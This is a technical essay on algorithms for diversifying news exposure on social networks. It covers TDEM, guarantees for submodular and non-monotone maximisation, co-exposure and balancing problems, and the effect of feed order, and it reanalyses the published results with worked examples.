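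The six topic networks also test this balance only weakly. Their sharing probabilities came from earlier estimates for each link, reduced for distance in leaning, and Aslay and colleagues then added 0.01 to all of them. On five of the six, the average was 0.011 to 0.014, so the added constant made up most of it. The stronger tests are the ten networks that use the formula above, the largest of which has 5,454 users.

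The simple rules are also weak baselines, because none of them estimates how far an article will spread. A stronger comparison, with an algorithm that maximises reach and ignores leanings, would have shown how much of TDEM's lead comes from taking diversity into account.

TDEM scored lower than MYOPIC, 0.433 against 0.449, on a dense network with about 42 links per user. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because Aslay and colleagues scored every method on the samples that TDEM had used to make its choices, which if anything favours TDEM. The greedy rule therefore reached at most 96% of the best possible score on those samples. This is consistent with the guarantee, which does not ensure that the greedy rule will beat every other method.

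### How TDEM adapts to sharing

The 2018 version uses the range score and describes the chosen allocations in more detail. On most of the larger networks, TDEM placed all 25 articles, while the simple rules placed between 5 and 18. TDEM's allocations also changed when Aslay and colleagues made sharing fall off more steeply with distance.

On the dense network where TDEM lost in 2021, the average distance between the chosen users and their articles dropped from 0.97 to 0.23 because TDEM switched to articles that people there would still pass on. On a sparse network with fewer than three links per user, the average distance rose from 1.32 to 1.92. Articles would hardly have spread there, so TDEM mostly showed strongly opposing articles directly to users near the extremes. This is the same trade-off as in the example of Ana and her followers.

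The simple rules in 2018 were different. One of them, WEIGHT, multiplied a user's number of links by the distance between her leaning and the article's. The summary table swaps WEIGHT's scores on two networks, so it wrongly shows WEIGHT ahead of TDEM, by 642.8 to 147.8, on one network of Twitter exchanges. WEIGHT scored 107.2 there, according to the detailed results, and 642.8 on the other network, where TDEM scored 790.5. TDEM therefore scored higher on both networks.

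### What the low scores mean

On the fracking network and 13 others, TDEM's reported average is lower than the score the formula gives when no articles are shown, so the reported figures probably leave out this starting score.

TDEM's memory use supports this inference. It needed about 400 gigabytes on the fracking network, compared with 3.4 on the largest network. If the algorithm had counted the starting score, the best average on the fracking network would have been at least 0.195, and about 700,000 samples would have been enough. An average of 0.001 requires about 138 million samples, which fits the memory figure much better.

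The low averages on the large topic networks are partly due to the budget. The fracking network has 50 placements, or one for every 7,500 users. Without sharing, the average could not exceed 0.00013, even if each placement gave a different user a perfect score. Most of the reported 0.001 must therefore come from sharing.

The guarantee also puts an upper limit on what any allocation could achieve. If TDEM's average is below 0.0015 and it reaches at least 30% of the optimum, no allocation of 50 placements can average more than 0.005. An algorithm can therefore be close to the optimum while almost nobody's news changes. On the largest network, the same calculation shows only that the best average lies between 0.122 and about 0.41.

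However, the 2021 fracking result is hard to reconcile with the 2018 version, which used the same network, budget and sharing probabilities but reported a total range of 22,037. Nobody's range can exceed 2, so the 2018 allocation must have reached at least 11,000 users on average. The 2021 average of 0.001 gives a total of only about 374 across the network, or 0.03 for each of 11,000 users. Yet under the squared-gap formula, an article at 0 adds 0.4 for a user at 0.8. The size of the effect on this network is therefore uncertain, although it is small in both versions, since even the 2018 total is an average range of only 0.06 out of a possible 2.

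All of these scores come from simulations. The links between users are real, and the leanings come from data about what people retweeted, followed or published, but no platform placed the articles, and nobody observed whether users read them or passed them on. The simulations also let each article spread independently of the others. *Mitigating Filter Bubbles Under a Competitive Diffusion Model* (Banerjee and Lakshmanan) criticises earlier work on balancing exposure for ignoring competition between opposing views.

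### Faster methods from 2026

Recent work has made the single-item problem much faster to solve. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) describes reverse sampling as the state of the art, with a running time proportional to the number of links times the number of placements. The original 2014 paper claimed a running time without the second factor, but that claim was later corrected.

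Two papers have removed that factor while still guaranteeing almost 63% of the best possible reach. The algorithm in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) makes the placements in phases, and after each phase it draws new samples only from cases that the users chosen so far do not reach. The algorithm in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) reserves a small share of the placements for randomly chosen users, favouring those where continuing a backward search would take a lot of computation. Each search can then stop as soon as it reaches one of them. Zhang developed this method with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and credits Seddighin with the first result of this kind.

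Neither method carries over directly to the exposure problem. Both save time by ignoring a user once the item has reached her, but under the exposure score she may still gain from a different article. Both also assume a single cap on the total and no caps per user.

The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes other current diversity methods, which also spread a single message, in this case to many different communities. They make the audience more varied, but they do not give each user a wider range of articles.

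Požar replaces sampling with approximate formulas for how an item spreads. If each user starts with the item with some probability, a user's marginal gain is the rate at which expected reach rises with that user's probability. A standard technique, also used to train neural networks, calculates all these rates at once with about as much computation as evaluating the formula once. To save more time, the program chooses users in batches.

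Požar compared several such methods with existing ones on networks of up to 2.39 million users. One typically came within 0.65% of the best result that any method found. Another was typically 20 times as fast as IMM, the algorithm from which TDEM takes its sampling procedure. Unlike reverse sampling, these methods have no guaranteed ratio.

This approach might suit the exposure problem better than the faster sampling methods. Articles spread independently in the model, so a user's expected score depends only on her probability of receiving each one, which the formulas could estimate separately for each article. Požar's tests cover only a single item, so they don't show whether the estimates would be accurate enough to choose among 12 million pairs.

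## What if showing people more makes the total worse?

The greedy guarantee requires a monotone score. The range score is always monotone, but a platform may also care whether its users are better off, or at least whether they stay. If the score includes either, an extra article can lower it, and the proof no longer applies.

### How an extra article can lower the total

Adding an article can lower a feed's total score, because a crowded feed makes it harder to find anything. Suppose the first article in Ana's feed adds 3 to the score, the second adds 1, the third subtracts 1 and the fourth subtracts 3. The totals are 3, 4, 3 and 0. Each article contributes less than the one before, so the score is submodular, but it falls after the second article.

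Evidence that people tire of content doesn't by itself show that returns turn negative. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) describes how each further advertisement is worth less when the user has already seen many, but a score in which the hundredth advertisement adds almost nothing is still monotone. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) used film and music data to look for the point at which more unfamiliar content stops helping, and found that returns often became smaller, unstable or negative. The turning point differed between users and between recommendation models.

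A platform that knew each user's turning point could set her cap there, but articles from friends could still overload her.

Annoyed users may also leave, and the platform then loses all the views they would have added later. In a survey reported in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), 67% of users said they thought less of a recommender the more unwanted items they had to tolerate, and 70% said they would leave and not return if this kept increasing. The 70% figure reflects stated intentions, and people may well stay longer than they predict.

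Some articles, such as false medical advice, do harm even in a short feed. Others are good for some readers and bad for others. Abebe, Adamic and Kleinberg (2017), in *Mitigating Overexposure in Viral Marketing*, collect examples of products that suffered from reaching more people. Businesses that offered Groupon discounts got lower ratings on Yelp, possibly because the discounts attracted customers less likely to enjoy what the businesses sold. Books that won prestigious prizes gained readers, but their average ratings fell. Similarly, an article that opposes a reader's opinion could harden that opinion instead of broadening it.

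### Full slots do not solve the problem

One could reply that a platform never has to compare a short feed with a long one. If the app always shows Ana four posts, it only has to choose which four, and it doesn't matter whether a fifth would annoy her.

But the proof of the guarantee does depend on how longer feeds score, because it assumes that the best allocation *O* and the greedy allocation *S* combined score at least as much as *O* alone. If each allocation gives Ana four posts, the combined set can give her eight. The platform never shows her a feed that long, but the proof works only if the score is monotone for such feeds too.

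Suppose Ana is the only user and has two slots. Each ordinary post is worth 1. A provocative post is worth 1.01 but cancels the value of every other post, because Ana spends the rest of her visit arguing in the replies. In a feed of at most two posts, adding a post never lowers the score, since adding the provocative post to an ordinary one raises it from 1 to 1.01. The greedy rule picks the provocative post first and ends at 1.01, while two ordinary posts would score 2. This is only 50.5% of the optimum, although the greedy guarantee for two placements under a monotone score is 75%.

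The score first falls in a feed of three posts, where adding the provocative post to two ordinary ones lowers the total from 2 to 1.01. Changing the scores of three-post feeds wouldn't fix this, because the greedy rule never evaluates those feeds. It would make the same choices and fall short of 75% again.

### How badly the greedy rule can fail

With more slots, the rule can lose almost everything. Suppose Ana has *n* slots, there are *n* ordinary posts worth 1 each, and the provocative post is worth 2 and again cancels all the others:

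| Ana's feed | Score |
|---|---|
| *j* ordinary posts | *j* |
| The provocative post and any number of ordinary posts | 2 |

This score is never negative, and it is submodular because no post's gain grows as the feed gets longer. An ordinary post adds 1 if the provocative post is absent and 0 if it is present. The provocative post adds 2 − *j* to a feed with *j* ordinary posts.

The greedy rule starts with the provocative post, because 2 is the largest gain available. No other post can then raise the score, so it stays at 2 even if the rule fills the remaining slots with ordinary posts. The optimum is *n*, so the rule gets 20% of the optimum with ten slots and 0.2% with a thousand.

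The platform would not notice the problem from the greedy run. For monotone scores, it can calculate an upper bound on the optimum. Here that bound would be 2 + 0 = 2, which would suggest that the greedy feed is optimal. But the bound relies on the same step of the proof, so it fails too.

If extra content can lower the score by only a limited amount, part of the guarantee still holds. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) calls a score *m-monotone* if adding to a set always leaves at least a share *m* of its value. When the only constraint is a cap on the total number of items, the greedy rule guarantees *m* × (1 − 1/*e*) of the optimum. In the example with ten ordinary posts, *m* is 0.2 and the guarantee is about 13%. If additions never remove more than a tenth of a set's value, *m* is 0.9 and the guarantee is 57%.

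Applying the same change to the proof for caps per user gives a guarantee of *m*/2, or 45% when *m* is 0.9, provided the rule stops when no placement would raise the score. Mild overload therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly. However, *m* is hard to establish because it again depends on feeds longer than any the platform shows.

### Algorithms that allow for harmful additions

Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints*, showed that adding a little randomness restores a guarantee. Their *random greedy* algorithm applies when the total number of placements is capped at *k*. At each step it finds the *k* items with the largest gains and picks one of them with equal probability. The candidates include blank items worth 0, so the algorithm never has to pick an item that lowers the total.

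Suppose Ana has 100 slots and there are 100 ordinary posts. The provocative post is one of the 100 candidates at the first step, and again at the second, when its gain has fallen to 1. After two ordinary posts its gain is 0, and the algorithm never considers it again if ties go to blank items, so it has about a 2% chance of being picked. If it isn't picked, some later steps pick blank items, and the feed ends with about 63 ordinary posts on average. Across both cases, the expected score is about 62, compared with 2 for the ordinary greedy rule.

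The proof uses the fact that the algorithm picks any particular item with probability at most 1/*k* at each step. After *i* steps, an item is therefore still absent with probability at least (1 − 1/*k*)^*i*. For a submodular score that is never negative, this limits the average damage that the chosen set *S*ᵢ can do to the best set *O*:

average of *f*(*O* and *S*ᵢ together) ≥ (1 − 1/*k*)^*i* × *f*(*O*)

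This replaces the assumption that adding to *O* never lowers the score. Each step then closes, on average, at least 1/*k* of the gap between this quantity and the current score. After *k* steps, the algorithm reaches at least (1 − 1/*k*)^(*k*−1) of the optimum, which is always more than 1/*e*, or about 37%. If the score is monotone, the same algorithm guarantees 63%, so a platform that is unsure whether its score is monotone can use it without giving up the better guarantee. Both guarantees are averages over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can do worse.

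Buchbinder and colleagues also consider feeds that must be exactly full. Filling the last slots never lowers a monotone score, but here it can force the algorithm to include items that lower the score. They guarantee at least 35.6% in this case. *Non-monotone submodular maximization under matroid and knapsack constraints* (2009) had earlier guaranteed about a sixth.

*Deterministic Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid in Nearly Linear Time* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that guarantees at least a quarter of the optimum under a matroid constraint, such as caps per user, without using randomness. The algorithm builds two allocations, *S*₁ and *S*₂, at the same time. At each step it considers adding each unused pair to either allocation and makes the addition with the largest gain. It stops when no addition would raise either allocation's score, and returns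 the allocation with the higher score.

In the provocative-post example, the provocative post goes into one feed. Every ordinary post is then worth 0 there and 1 in the other feed, so they all go into the other feed, which reaches the optimum. In general, a harmful pair can spoil only one of the two allocations, because they have no pairs in common. Submodularity turns this into an inequality:

*f*(*O* and *S*₁) + *f*(*O* and *S*₂) ≥ *f*(*O*) + *f*(*O*, *S*₁ and *S*₂ together) ≥ *f*(*O*)

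The two allocations therefore lower the score of *O* by at most *f*(*O*) in total. The last step works only because the score cannot be negative.

One of their applications is monitoring a social network by watching selected users, with a cap on the number from each group. The groups might be based on age or political leaning. The score is the amount of content that can flow from chosen users to unchosen ones, so a link no longer counts if the users at both ends are chosen. The experiment used an artificial network of 3,000 users assigned to five groups at random, so it didn't test how political groups differ. A faster version of the algorithm scored about as well as three others and ran more than ten times as fast.

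### The best guarantee in 2026

Other researchers have raised the guarantee under a matroid well above a quarter. A 2024 algorithm by Buchbinder and Feldman reached 40.1% using random choices, and *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matched that without random choices. *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Lu, 2026) reached 4/9, or 44.4%, for a continuous version of the problem, where each item has a level between 0 and 1. Later in October 2026, *A (2√3 − 3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Du, 2026) raised this to 2√3 − 3, or 46.4%, and showed that the guarantee also holds for choosing sets under any matroid.

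Aggarwal and Du's algorithm gives each pair a probability, as the continuous greedy algorithm does, and then lowers all the probabilities before turning them into placements. A probability *r* of up to about 0.13 becomes 1 − *e*^(−*r*), and a larger one becomes *r*/(0.866 + *r*). Even a pair with probability 1 is therefore included only about 54% of the time. As with random greedy, this protects the result because no pair that might do damage is certain to be included.

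There is little room for improvement. The best known upper limit on the guarantee stood at 47.8% for 15 years until Feldman and Kuhnle lowered it to 8/17, or 47.06%, in October 2026. Aggarwal and Lu, working at the same time, proved a limit of 47.04%. This last limit applies to every algorithm that evaluates the score on a reasonable number of sets, even if the only constraint is a cap on the total number of items.

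| Algorithm | Constraint | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy rule | Any of these | None |
| Random greedy, by Buchbinder and colleagues | Cap on the total | 37% |
| Two allocations, by Han and colleagues | Matroid | 25% |
| Deterministic method of Chen and colleagues | Matroid | 40.1% |
| Lowered probabilities, by Aggarwal and Du | Matroid | 46.4% |
| Upper limit, by Aggarwal and Lu | Cap on the total or matroid | 47.04% |

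The 37% and 46.4% guarantees hold on average over random choices. The best possible guarantee for monotone scores is 63%, about 17 percentage points higher than the 46.4% guarantee, which allows for harmful additions.

The better algorithms are also much slower. Aggarwal and Du's bound on the number of score evaluations grows with at least the fifth power of the number of pairs. Aslay and colleagues tested their method on networks with up to about 12 million pairs, and the fifth power of 12 million has 36 digits. A platform of that size would have to use one of the simpler methods.

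### Why these algorithms do not rescue the network model

All of these algorithms need a submodular score. Harm that spreads through a network generally breaks this condition as well.

Suppose Ben follows both Ana and Cleo, who pass on everything they receive. An article has a value of 1 for Ana, 1 for Cleo and −1.5 for Ben, perhaps because it insults a group he belongs to.

| Who receives the article from the platform | Ana and Cleo | Ben | Total |
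|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cleo | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ana and Cleo | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Showing the article to Cleo lowers the total by 0.5 if Ana doesn't have it, but raises it by 1 if she does, because Ben has then already seen the article and seeing it again does him no further harm. The marginal gain from showing it to Cleo is larger once Ana has it, so the score is not submodular. A greedy rule that adds a placement only when the total rises would place nothing and score 0, although the best allocation scores 0.5.

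This also happens when Ana and Cleo are not certain to share. If each passes the article to Ben with probability one half, placing it with one of them causes him an average harm of 0.75, and placing it with the other as well adds 0.375. The harm from an article has diminishing returns for the same reason that its reach does. But the score subtracts the harm, and subtracting something with diminishing returns produces increasing returns.

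The same problem arises with overload once users share articles. Without sharing, the third article in the earlier example lowers Ana's value by 1 whenever she already has two others. With sharing, a placement that brings her that article lowers her value by 1 if the article is new to her and leaves it unchanged if a friend has already sent it.

The objective can fail to be submodular when users leave, even without a network. If Ana closes her account after a third unwanted article, the platform loses all her future visits by showing her that article, but loses nothing more by allocating her a fourth, which she never sees.

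The non-monotone algorithms still apply if the harm comes from the placement itself. If every placement annoys its recipient by a fixed amount, the total harm is additive across placements, so subtracting it from a submodular score leaves the score submodular, however widely the article then spreads.

The total may still be negative for some allocations, which the theorems don't allow. Feldman and Kuhnle note that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum unless totals are non-negative. Adding a large enough constant to every total meets this condition but makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Suppose the best allocation has a total of 100 and the platform adds 1,000 to every total. A guarantee of a quarter now means at least 275 out of 1,100, which allows a real total of −725. Han and colleagues do something similar in a marketing example, where they add to the revenue a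 budget large enough to cover the cost of every possible placement.

### Counting users who see both sides or neither

Some problems that fail both conditions still have enough structure for a guarantee. *Balancing information exposure in social networks* (Garimella, Parotsidis and colleagues, 2017) studies two opposing campaigns whose supporters are already spreading their messages. The platform can recruit *k* more users in total to spread one message or the other. It wants as many users as possible to be *balanced*, meaning they see both messages or neither.

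This score can fall when a user sees more, so it is not monotone. If Ben has seen nothing, he counts as balanced. A message in favour of a carbon tax then lowers the score by 1, and a message against the tax raises the score by 1. The second message would have lowered the score by 1 if Ben had seen it alone, so its gain has grown from −1 to 1, which means the score is not submodular either.

Garimella and colleagues divide users into two groups, according to what they would see if the platform did nothing:

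- Users whom at least one campaign already reaches. Let Ω be the expected number of balanced users among them. Nobody in this group can go back to having seen nothing, so a new message either supplies a missing side or changes nothing. Ω is therefore monotone and submodular.
- Users whom neither campaign reaches. Let Ψ be the expected number of balanced users among them. They are all balanced at the start, so Ψ is at its maximum when the platform does nothing.

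The total score Φ is Ω + Ψ. The algorithm runs the greedy rule on Ω alone, then compares Φ for the result with Φ for doing nothing and keeps the better of the two.

Let *O* be the best choice, *S* the greedy choice and *c* = 1 − 1/*e*. The greedy guarantee means that Ω(*O*) is at most Ω(*S*)/*c*, and Ψ(*O*) is at most Ψ(∅). Therefore:

Φ(*O*) ≤ Ω(*S*)/*c* + Ψ(∅) ≤ (Ω(*S*) + Ψ(∅))/*c* ≤ (2/*c*) × the larger of Φ(*S*) and Φ(∅)

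The last step holds because Φ(*S*) is at least Ω(*S*) and Φ(∅) is at least Ψ(∅). So the algorithm guarantees *c*/2 of the optimum, or about 32%. If there were also caps per user, the greedy rule would guarantee only half of the best Ω, and the same argument would give a quarter of the optimum.

The value of this guarantee depends on what users already see. If 900 of 1,000 users see only one side and the rest see neither, doing nothing scores 100. If the best choice would balance everybody, the guarantee of about 316 is an improvement. But if 900 users see neither side and 100 see one, doing nothing already scores 900, so the guarantee adds nothing and the algorithm may return an empty allocation. Unlike the range score, this score also counts a user who knows nothing about the debate as a success.

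The guarantee also depends on counting balanced users instead of unbalanced ones. Minimising the number of unbalanced users leads to the same best choice, but Garimella and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number can be zero is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can therefore guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

They tested several algorithms in simulations on six Twitter networks, with topics including abortion, Brexit and fracking. The algorithm that ignores Ψ generally did worse than their other methods, because it can create many new unbalanced users. Another method, Hedge, usually did better. At each step it compares recruiting users for either campaign or both, and its choice is at least as good as recruiting one user to spread both messages. Hedge has the same 32% guarantee if a user who passes on one message always passes on the other too,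 but no known guarantee if the messages spread independently. When they spread independently, which is more realistic, Hedge left about half as many unbalanced users, on average, as recruiting the people with the most followers.

### Articles that suit only some readers

Before running any algorithm, a platform can remove an article that harms everybody. An article that some readers welcome and others resent is harder to handle. Abebe and colleagues model this case for products, but their model works equally well for articles.

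The company knows in advance who will accept the product and who will reject it. People who accept it recommend it to all their contacts, while people who reject it tell nobody. The company gains *p* for each person who sees the product and accepts it, and loses *q* for each person who sees it and rejects it.

The effect in Ben's example is central to this model. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 1, and two separate pairs of friends would accept the product. Both pairs have the same three contacts, who would all reject it. Approaching either pair gives 2 − 3 = −1, but approaching both gives 4 − 3 = 1, because the three contacts reject it only once.

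If the company can approach as many people as it likes, a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum. It treats each connected group of accepting people as a project with a fixed income, and each rejecting contact as a cost that the company pays only once, even if that person is a contact of several chosen groups. A standard network-flow method then finds the most profitable combination of groups.

Abebe and colleagues also allow for people who accept a product without recommending it. Approaching them is always worthwhile, because they don't tell anyone else about it. In simulations on an email network of 986 people and a text-message network of 1,899, products with narrow appeal did best when the company approached almost only these people, and much worse when it approached everyone who would accept the product. A platform that maximises reach would instead give a niche article to the people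 most likely to pass it on. The simulations assigned people's tastes at random, so they show what the model implies but not how common the problem is.

If the company can approach only a limited number of people, the exact method no longer works, and no approximation can replace it. Suppose everyone who would accept a product has three links to others who would, but each link runs through a different person who would reject it. Let *p* be 2.1 and *q* be 1, and let the company approach at most three people. Three people who are all linked to one another have six rejecting contacts in total, so the total is 6.3 − 6 = 0.3. Any other three have at least seven, so the total is at most −0.7. Approaching one or two people also produces a loss.

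The company can therefore make a profit only if it finds three people who are all linked to one another. That is easy for three, but finding *k* such people in a large network is NP-hard when *k* is part of the input. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best possible profit would make a profit whenever one was possible, so it would also solve this problem. With a cap on placements, the same hardness assumption therefore rules out any fast algorithm that guarantees a fixed share of the optimum in this model.

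## What if articles, users or days affect one another?

The theorem behind the greedy guarantee only requires that no pair makes another more valuable. The score need not be additive, so the guarantee still holds even though Ana's range is not additive across articles.

The model does treat some things as separate, though:

- **Users.** The total is a sum of individual scores, and each user's score depends only on what she sees.
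- **Articles.** Each article spreads independently of the others.
- **Days.** Leanings and sharing probabilities stay fixed, so today's feed does not change how users react tomorrow.

These assumptions let us toss all the coins in advance in the proof and add up the results. Aslay and colleagues suggested trying other diversity functions and sharing probabilities, but only some alternatives keep the guarantee.

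### When only seeing both sides counts

Suppose a platform gets credit only for showing a user both sides of the carbon tax debate. The first article she sees is worth 0, and an article from the other side then adds 1, so returns increase.

Tu, Aslay and Gionis (2020) study this score in *Co-exposure Maximization in Online Social Networks*. Two opposing campaigns, red and blue, each get a limited number of users to start spreading their message. The platform chooses these users, and nobody may start both messages. Its goal is for as many people as possible to see both. The paper takes this goal from the equal-time rule for political campaigns in traditional media.

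Aslay worked on both papers, and the later one criticises the range score. Suppose 1,000 users have a leaning of 0. Half see only an article at −1 and the other half only an article at +1. The range score is 1,000 out of a possible 2,000, but nobody has seen both sides. This objection is strongest for users in the middle. A user at −1 who already knows her own side's arguments may need only one article at +1 to have seen both sides.

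Tu and colleagues use a small network to prove that co-exposure is neither submodular nor supermodular. In the version below, everyone passes on what they receive. Ana and Ben can start the red message, and Cleo, Dan and Eva can start the blue one. Ana and Cleo each reach Pia and Quinn, Dan reaches only Quinn, and Ben and Eva each reach only Rosa.

| Red starters | Blue starters | People who see both messages |
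|---|---|---|
| Ben | Cleo | 0 |
| Ana | Eva | 0 |
| Ana and Ben | Cleo and Eva | 3 |
| Ana | Cleo | 2 |
| Ana | Dan | 1 |
| Ana | Cleo and Dan | 2 |

Adding Ben and Cleo gains nothing at first but gains 3 once Ana and Eva have started, so the score is not submodular. Adding Ana and Cleo gains 2 at first but only 1 if Ana and Dan have already started, so it isn't supermodular either. (The published proof gives this last gain as 0, but the conclusion is the same.)

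The *submodularity ratio* measures how far a score is from being submodular. It is the largest number γ such that, for every allocation *L* and every group *X* of further pairs:

(sum of what each pair in *X* adds to *L* separately) ≥ γ × (what they add to *L* together)

The submodularity ratio γ of a monotone score is 1 if the score is submodular and lower otherwise. Each of the two pairs, Ben with Cleo and Ana with Eva, adds 0 on its own, but together they add 3. The ratio is therefore 0, and any guarantee that shrinks with it gives no useful bound.

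Tu and colleagues therefore maximise a different score that never exceeds the real one. They match each red starter with one or more blue starters, and count a person only if both messages reach her from the same match. With the same four starters, this score is 0 if Ana is matched with Eva and Ben with Cleo, but 3 if Ana is matched with Cleo and Ben with Eva. Each match covers a particular set of people, so the score is a form of coverage, which makes it submodular.

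This substitute can miss much of the real co-exposure. With *k* starters on each side, there are *k*² pairs of a red and a blue starter. These pairs can be divided into *k* groups so that each starter appears exactly once in each group. Anyone who sees both messages is reached by at least one pair, so the best group covers at least 1/*k* of these people.

The caps on starters do not form a matroid here, and with equal budgets the greedy rule guarantees only a third of the best substitute score. The overall guarantee is therefore 1/(3*k*) of the best possible co-exposure. If the budgets are *k*r and *k*b, and *k*r is not the larger, it is

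1 / ((1 + 2 × ⌈*k*b/*k*r⌉) × *k*r)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 20 starters on each side, the platform is sure of only 1.7% of the optimum. That is better than choosing just the best single match, which guarantees 1/*k*², or 0.25%. Under the usual hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, so there may be much better algorithms that nobody has found.

In simulations on four networks of 1,372 to 28,843 users, the algorithm did better than simple baselines, including one that chose starters whose immediate followers overlapped as much as possible.

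The problem is much easier if one side's placements are already fixed, because co-exposure is then monotone and submodular in the other side's placements. For example, if people already get left-wing articles from their friends and the platform only has to place right-wing ones, the greedy algorithm keeps its usual guarantee of one half under per-user caps.

### Three or more viewpoints

Many disputes have more than two sides. In the problem of Garimella and colleagues, users should see both sides or neither. *Balancing spreads of influence in a social network* extends this to any fixed number of campaigns, and counts a user if she sees none of them or at least a required number.

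If a user who passes on one message always passes on the others too, a fast algorithm can still guarantee a fixed share of the optimum. If the messages spread separately and users must see at least three of them, no fast algorithm can guarantee this, under a stronger hardness assumption than the usual one. When the requirement is exactly three messages, the paper's algorithm guarantees a share proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of users. With a million users, this is a thousandth of the optimum, up to a constant factor.

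The difficulty comes from users who are two views short, because neither missing article is worth anything to them without the other. The platform therefore has to search for good combinations. With a submodular score and a cap of *k* placements, the best single addition closes at least 1/*k* of the gap to the optimum. The paper's corresponding result for users who are two views short is that the best two additions together close at least 2/(*k*(*k* − 1)) of the gap. With 50 placements, that is 1/1,225, so 25 such steps, which use all 50 placements, are guaranteed to close only about 2% of the gap.

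### Articles that compete or help each other

Articles can also affect each other while they spread. Someone who has read an explainer may be more willing to share a technical analysis, and someone who has just shared one article on a carbon tax may not share another.

Lu, Chen and Lakshmanan (2015), in *From Competition to Complementarity*, model this for two products, such as a phone and a watch. People who adopt a product tell their contacts about it. Someone who hears about a product adopts it with a probability that depends only on whether she has adopted the other one. Someone who turned down the watch reconsiders if she later adopts a phone that makes it more useful.

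If two products help each other, or each competes with the other, giving one of them more starters never reduces its own reach. But if the first competes with the second while the second helps the first, giving a product more starters can reduce its own reach.

To apply this to articles, suppose each reader has a 50% chance of sharing the analysis if they haven't seen the explainer, and is certain to share it if they have shared the explainer. People who have already shared the analysis ignore the explainer, and everyone else who receives the explainer shares it. Ana gets the analysis from one friend and will later get the explainer through Ben, so she is certain to share the analysis eventually. Now the platform also places the analysis with somebody Ben follows. There is a 50% chance that Ben shares it and never passes on the explainer, in which case Ana's chance of sharing the analysis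 falls to 50%. Her overall chance is now 75%. If many people are in Ana's position, the extra placement reduces the analysis's total reach.

Submodularity fails more easily than monotonicity. If the explainer helps the analysis but is not affected by it, the reach of the analysis is submodular in its own placements, as long as the explainer's placements are fixed. If each helps the other, submodularity can fail. In one example by Lu and colleagues, adding a further starter raises one person's chance of adopting a product by 0.000089, but by 0.000129 if another starter has been added first. The difference is tiny, but submodularity does not allow the gain to grow at all, so the theorem does not apply.

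### The order of a feed

An allocation says which articles a user receives but not which comes first, and people pay more attention to the top of a list. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* replaces submodularity with a condition on lists. For any list *A*, any article *s* placed after it, any alternative article *t*, and any continuation *B*:

*f*(*A*, *s*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*A*, *s*, *B*) − *f*(*A*, *t*, *B*)

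Adding *s* to the end of a list gains at least as much as the finished list would lose if *t* replaced *s*.

This condition guarantees that the greedy list scores at least half as much as the optimal list. Suppose the articles in the optimal list are replaced with the greedy ones, one position at a time from the top. By the condition, each replacement lowers the score by at most what the optimal article would have added at the end of the greedy list so far. The greedy rule chose an article that added at least as much. The total loss is therefore at most the greedy list's score, so the optimal score is at most twice the greedy score.

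The greedy rule cannot guarantee more than about half of the best possible total when the order of articles matters. Suppose a front page has 101 patient readers, who look at two articles and want to see *x*, and 100 impatient readers, who look only at the first and want to see *y*. The greedy rule puts *x* first because that satisfies one more reader than *y* would. Putting *y* second then gains nothing, since the impatient readers have left. The rule satisfies 101 readers, while the opposite order would have satisfied all 201. For an unordered list with only a cap on its length, the rule would guarantee 63% of the best possible total.

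Earlier definitions for lists required that adding an article at the front never lowers the score, which is unrealistic here because a dull opening drives impatient readers away. The new condition allows a dull opening to lower the score, but it still fails if an argument is worth reading only after an explainer. The explainer adds nothing to the score when the rule considers it alone, yet replacing it would make the finished list worthless.

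### Diversity between friends

Users already affect one another in the original model, because they share articles. But Ana's score depends only on what she has seen. If diversity means a difference between friends, her score also depends on what her friends have seen.

*Tell me something my friends do not know* gives each user's whole news diet a value *s*, which in the main version is −1 or +1. Each friendship between users *i* and *j* has a weight *w*ij for its strength, and the score is

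the sum, over all friendships, of *w*ij × (*s*i − *s*j)²

The platform can switch a limited number of users to the opposite diet. If Ana and Ben's friendship has weight 1 and both their diets are at −1, they score 0. Switching either of them raises the score to 4, but switching both returns it to 0. If they start with opposite diets, they score 4. Switching one then lowers the score to 0, and switching the other as well restores it to 4. The score is therefore neither monotone nor submodular.

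The paper's proof that the problem is inapproximable gives some friendships negative weights, although the paper defines weights as non-negative. If no weight is negative and every switch costs the same, existing methods give a guarantee.

Let *D* be the total weight of friendships between people whose diets already differ. Switching a set of users creates new differences with friends outside the set whose diets matched theirs. The total weight of these new differences is never negative and is submodular, though not monotone, so the random greedy algorithm of Buchbinder and colleagues achieves at least 1/*e* of the maximum weight on average. No choice of users can score more than *D* plus that maximum. The better of doing nothing and the random greedy choice therefore achieves, on average, at least 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27%, of the best possible score.

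This guarantee covers the whole score, including the differences at the start. It is useful for a network of like-minded friends, where *D* is close to zero, but is of little use for judging how much an already diverse network could improve.

The paper's algorithms did better in experiments. They typically reached between 40% and 67% of the best possible score, based on calculated upper limits for that score. A fast greedy method scored very close to a much slower one.

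### When today's feed changes tomorrow's

The greedy guarantee can hold even when days affect one another. In the news-site model of Wang and colleagues, a topic that a reader covered on Monday adds nothing on Tuesday, so the total is not additive across days. Filling each visit greedily still guarantees at least half of the optimum.

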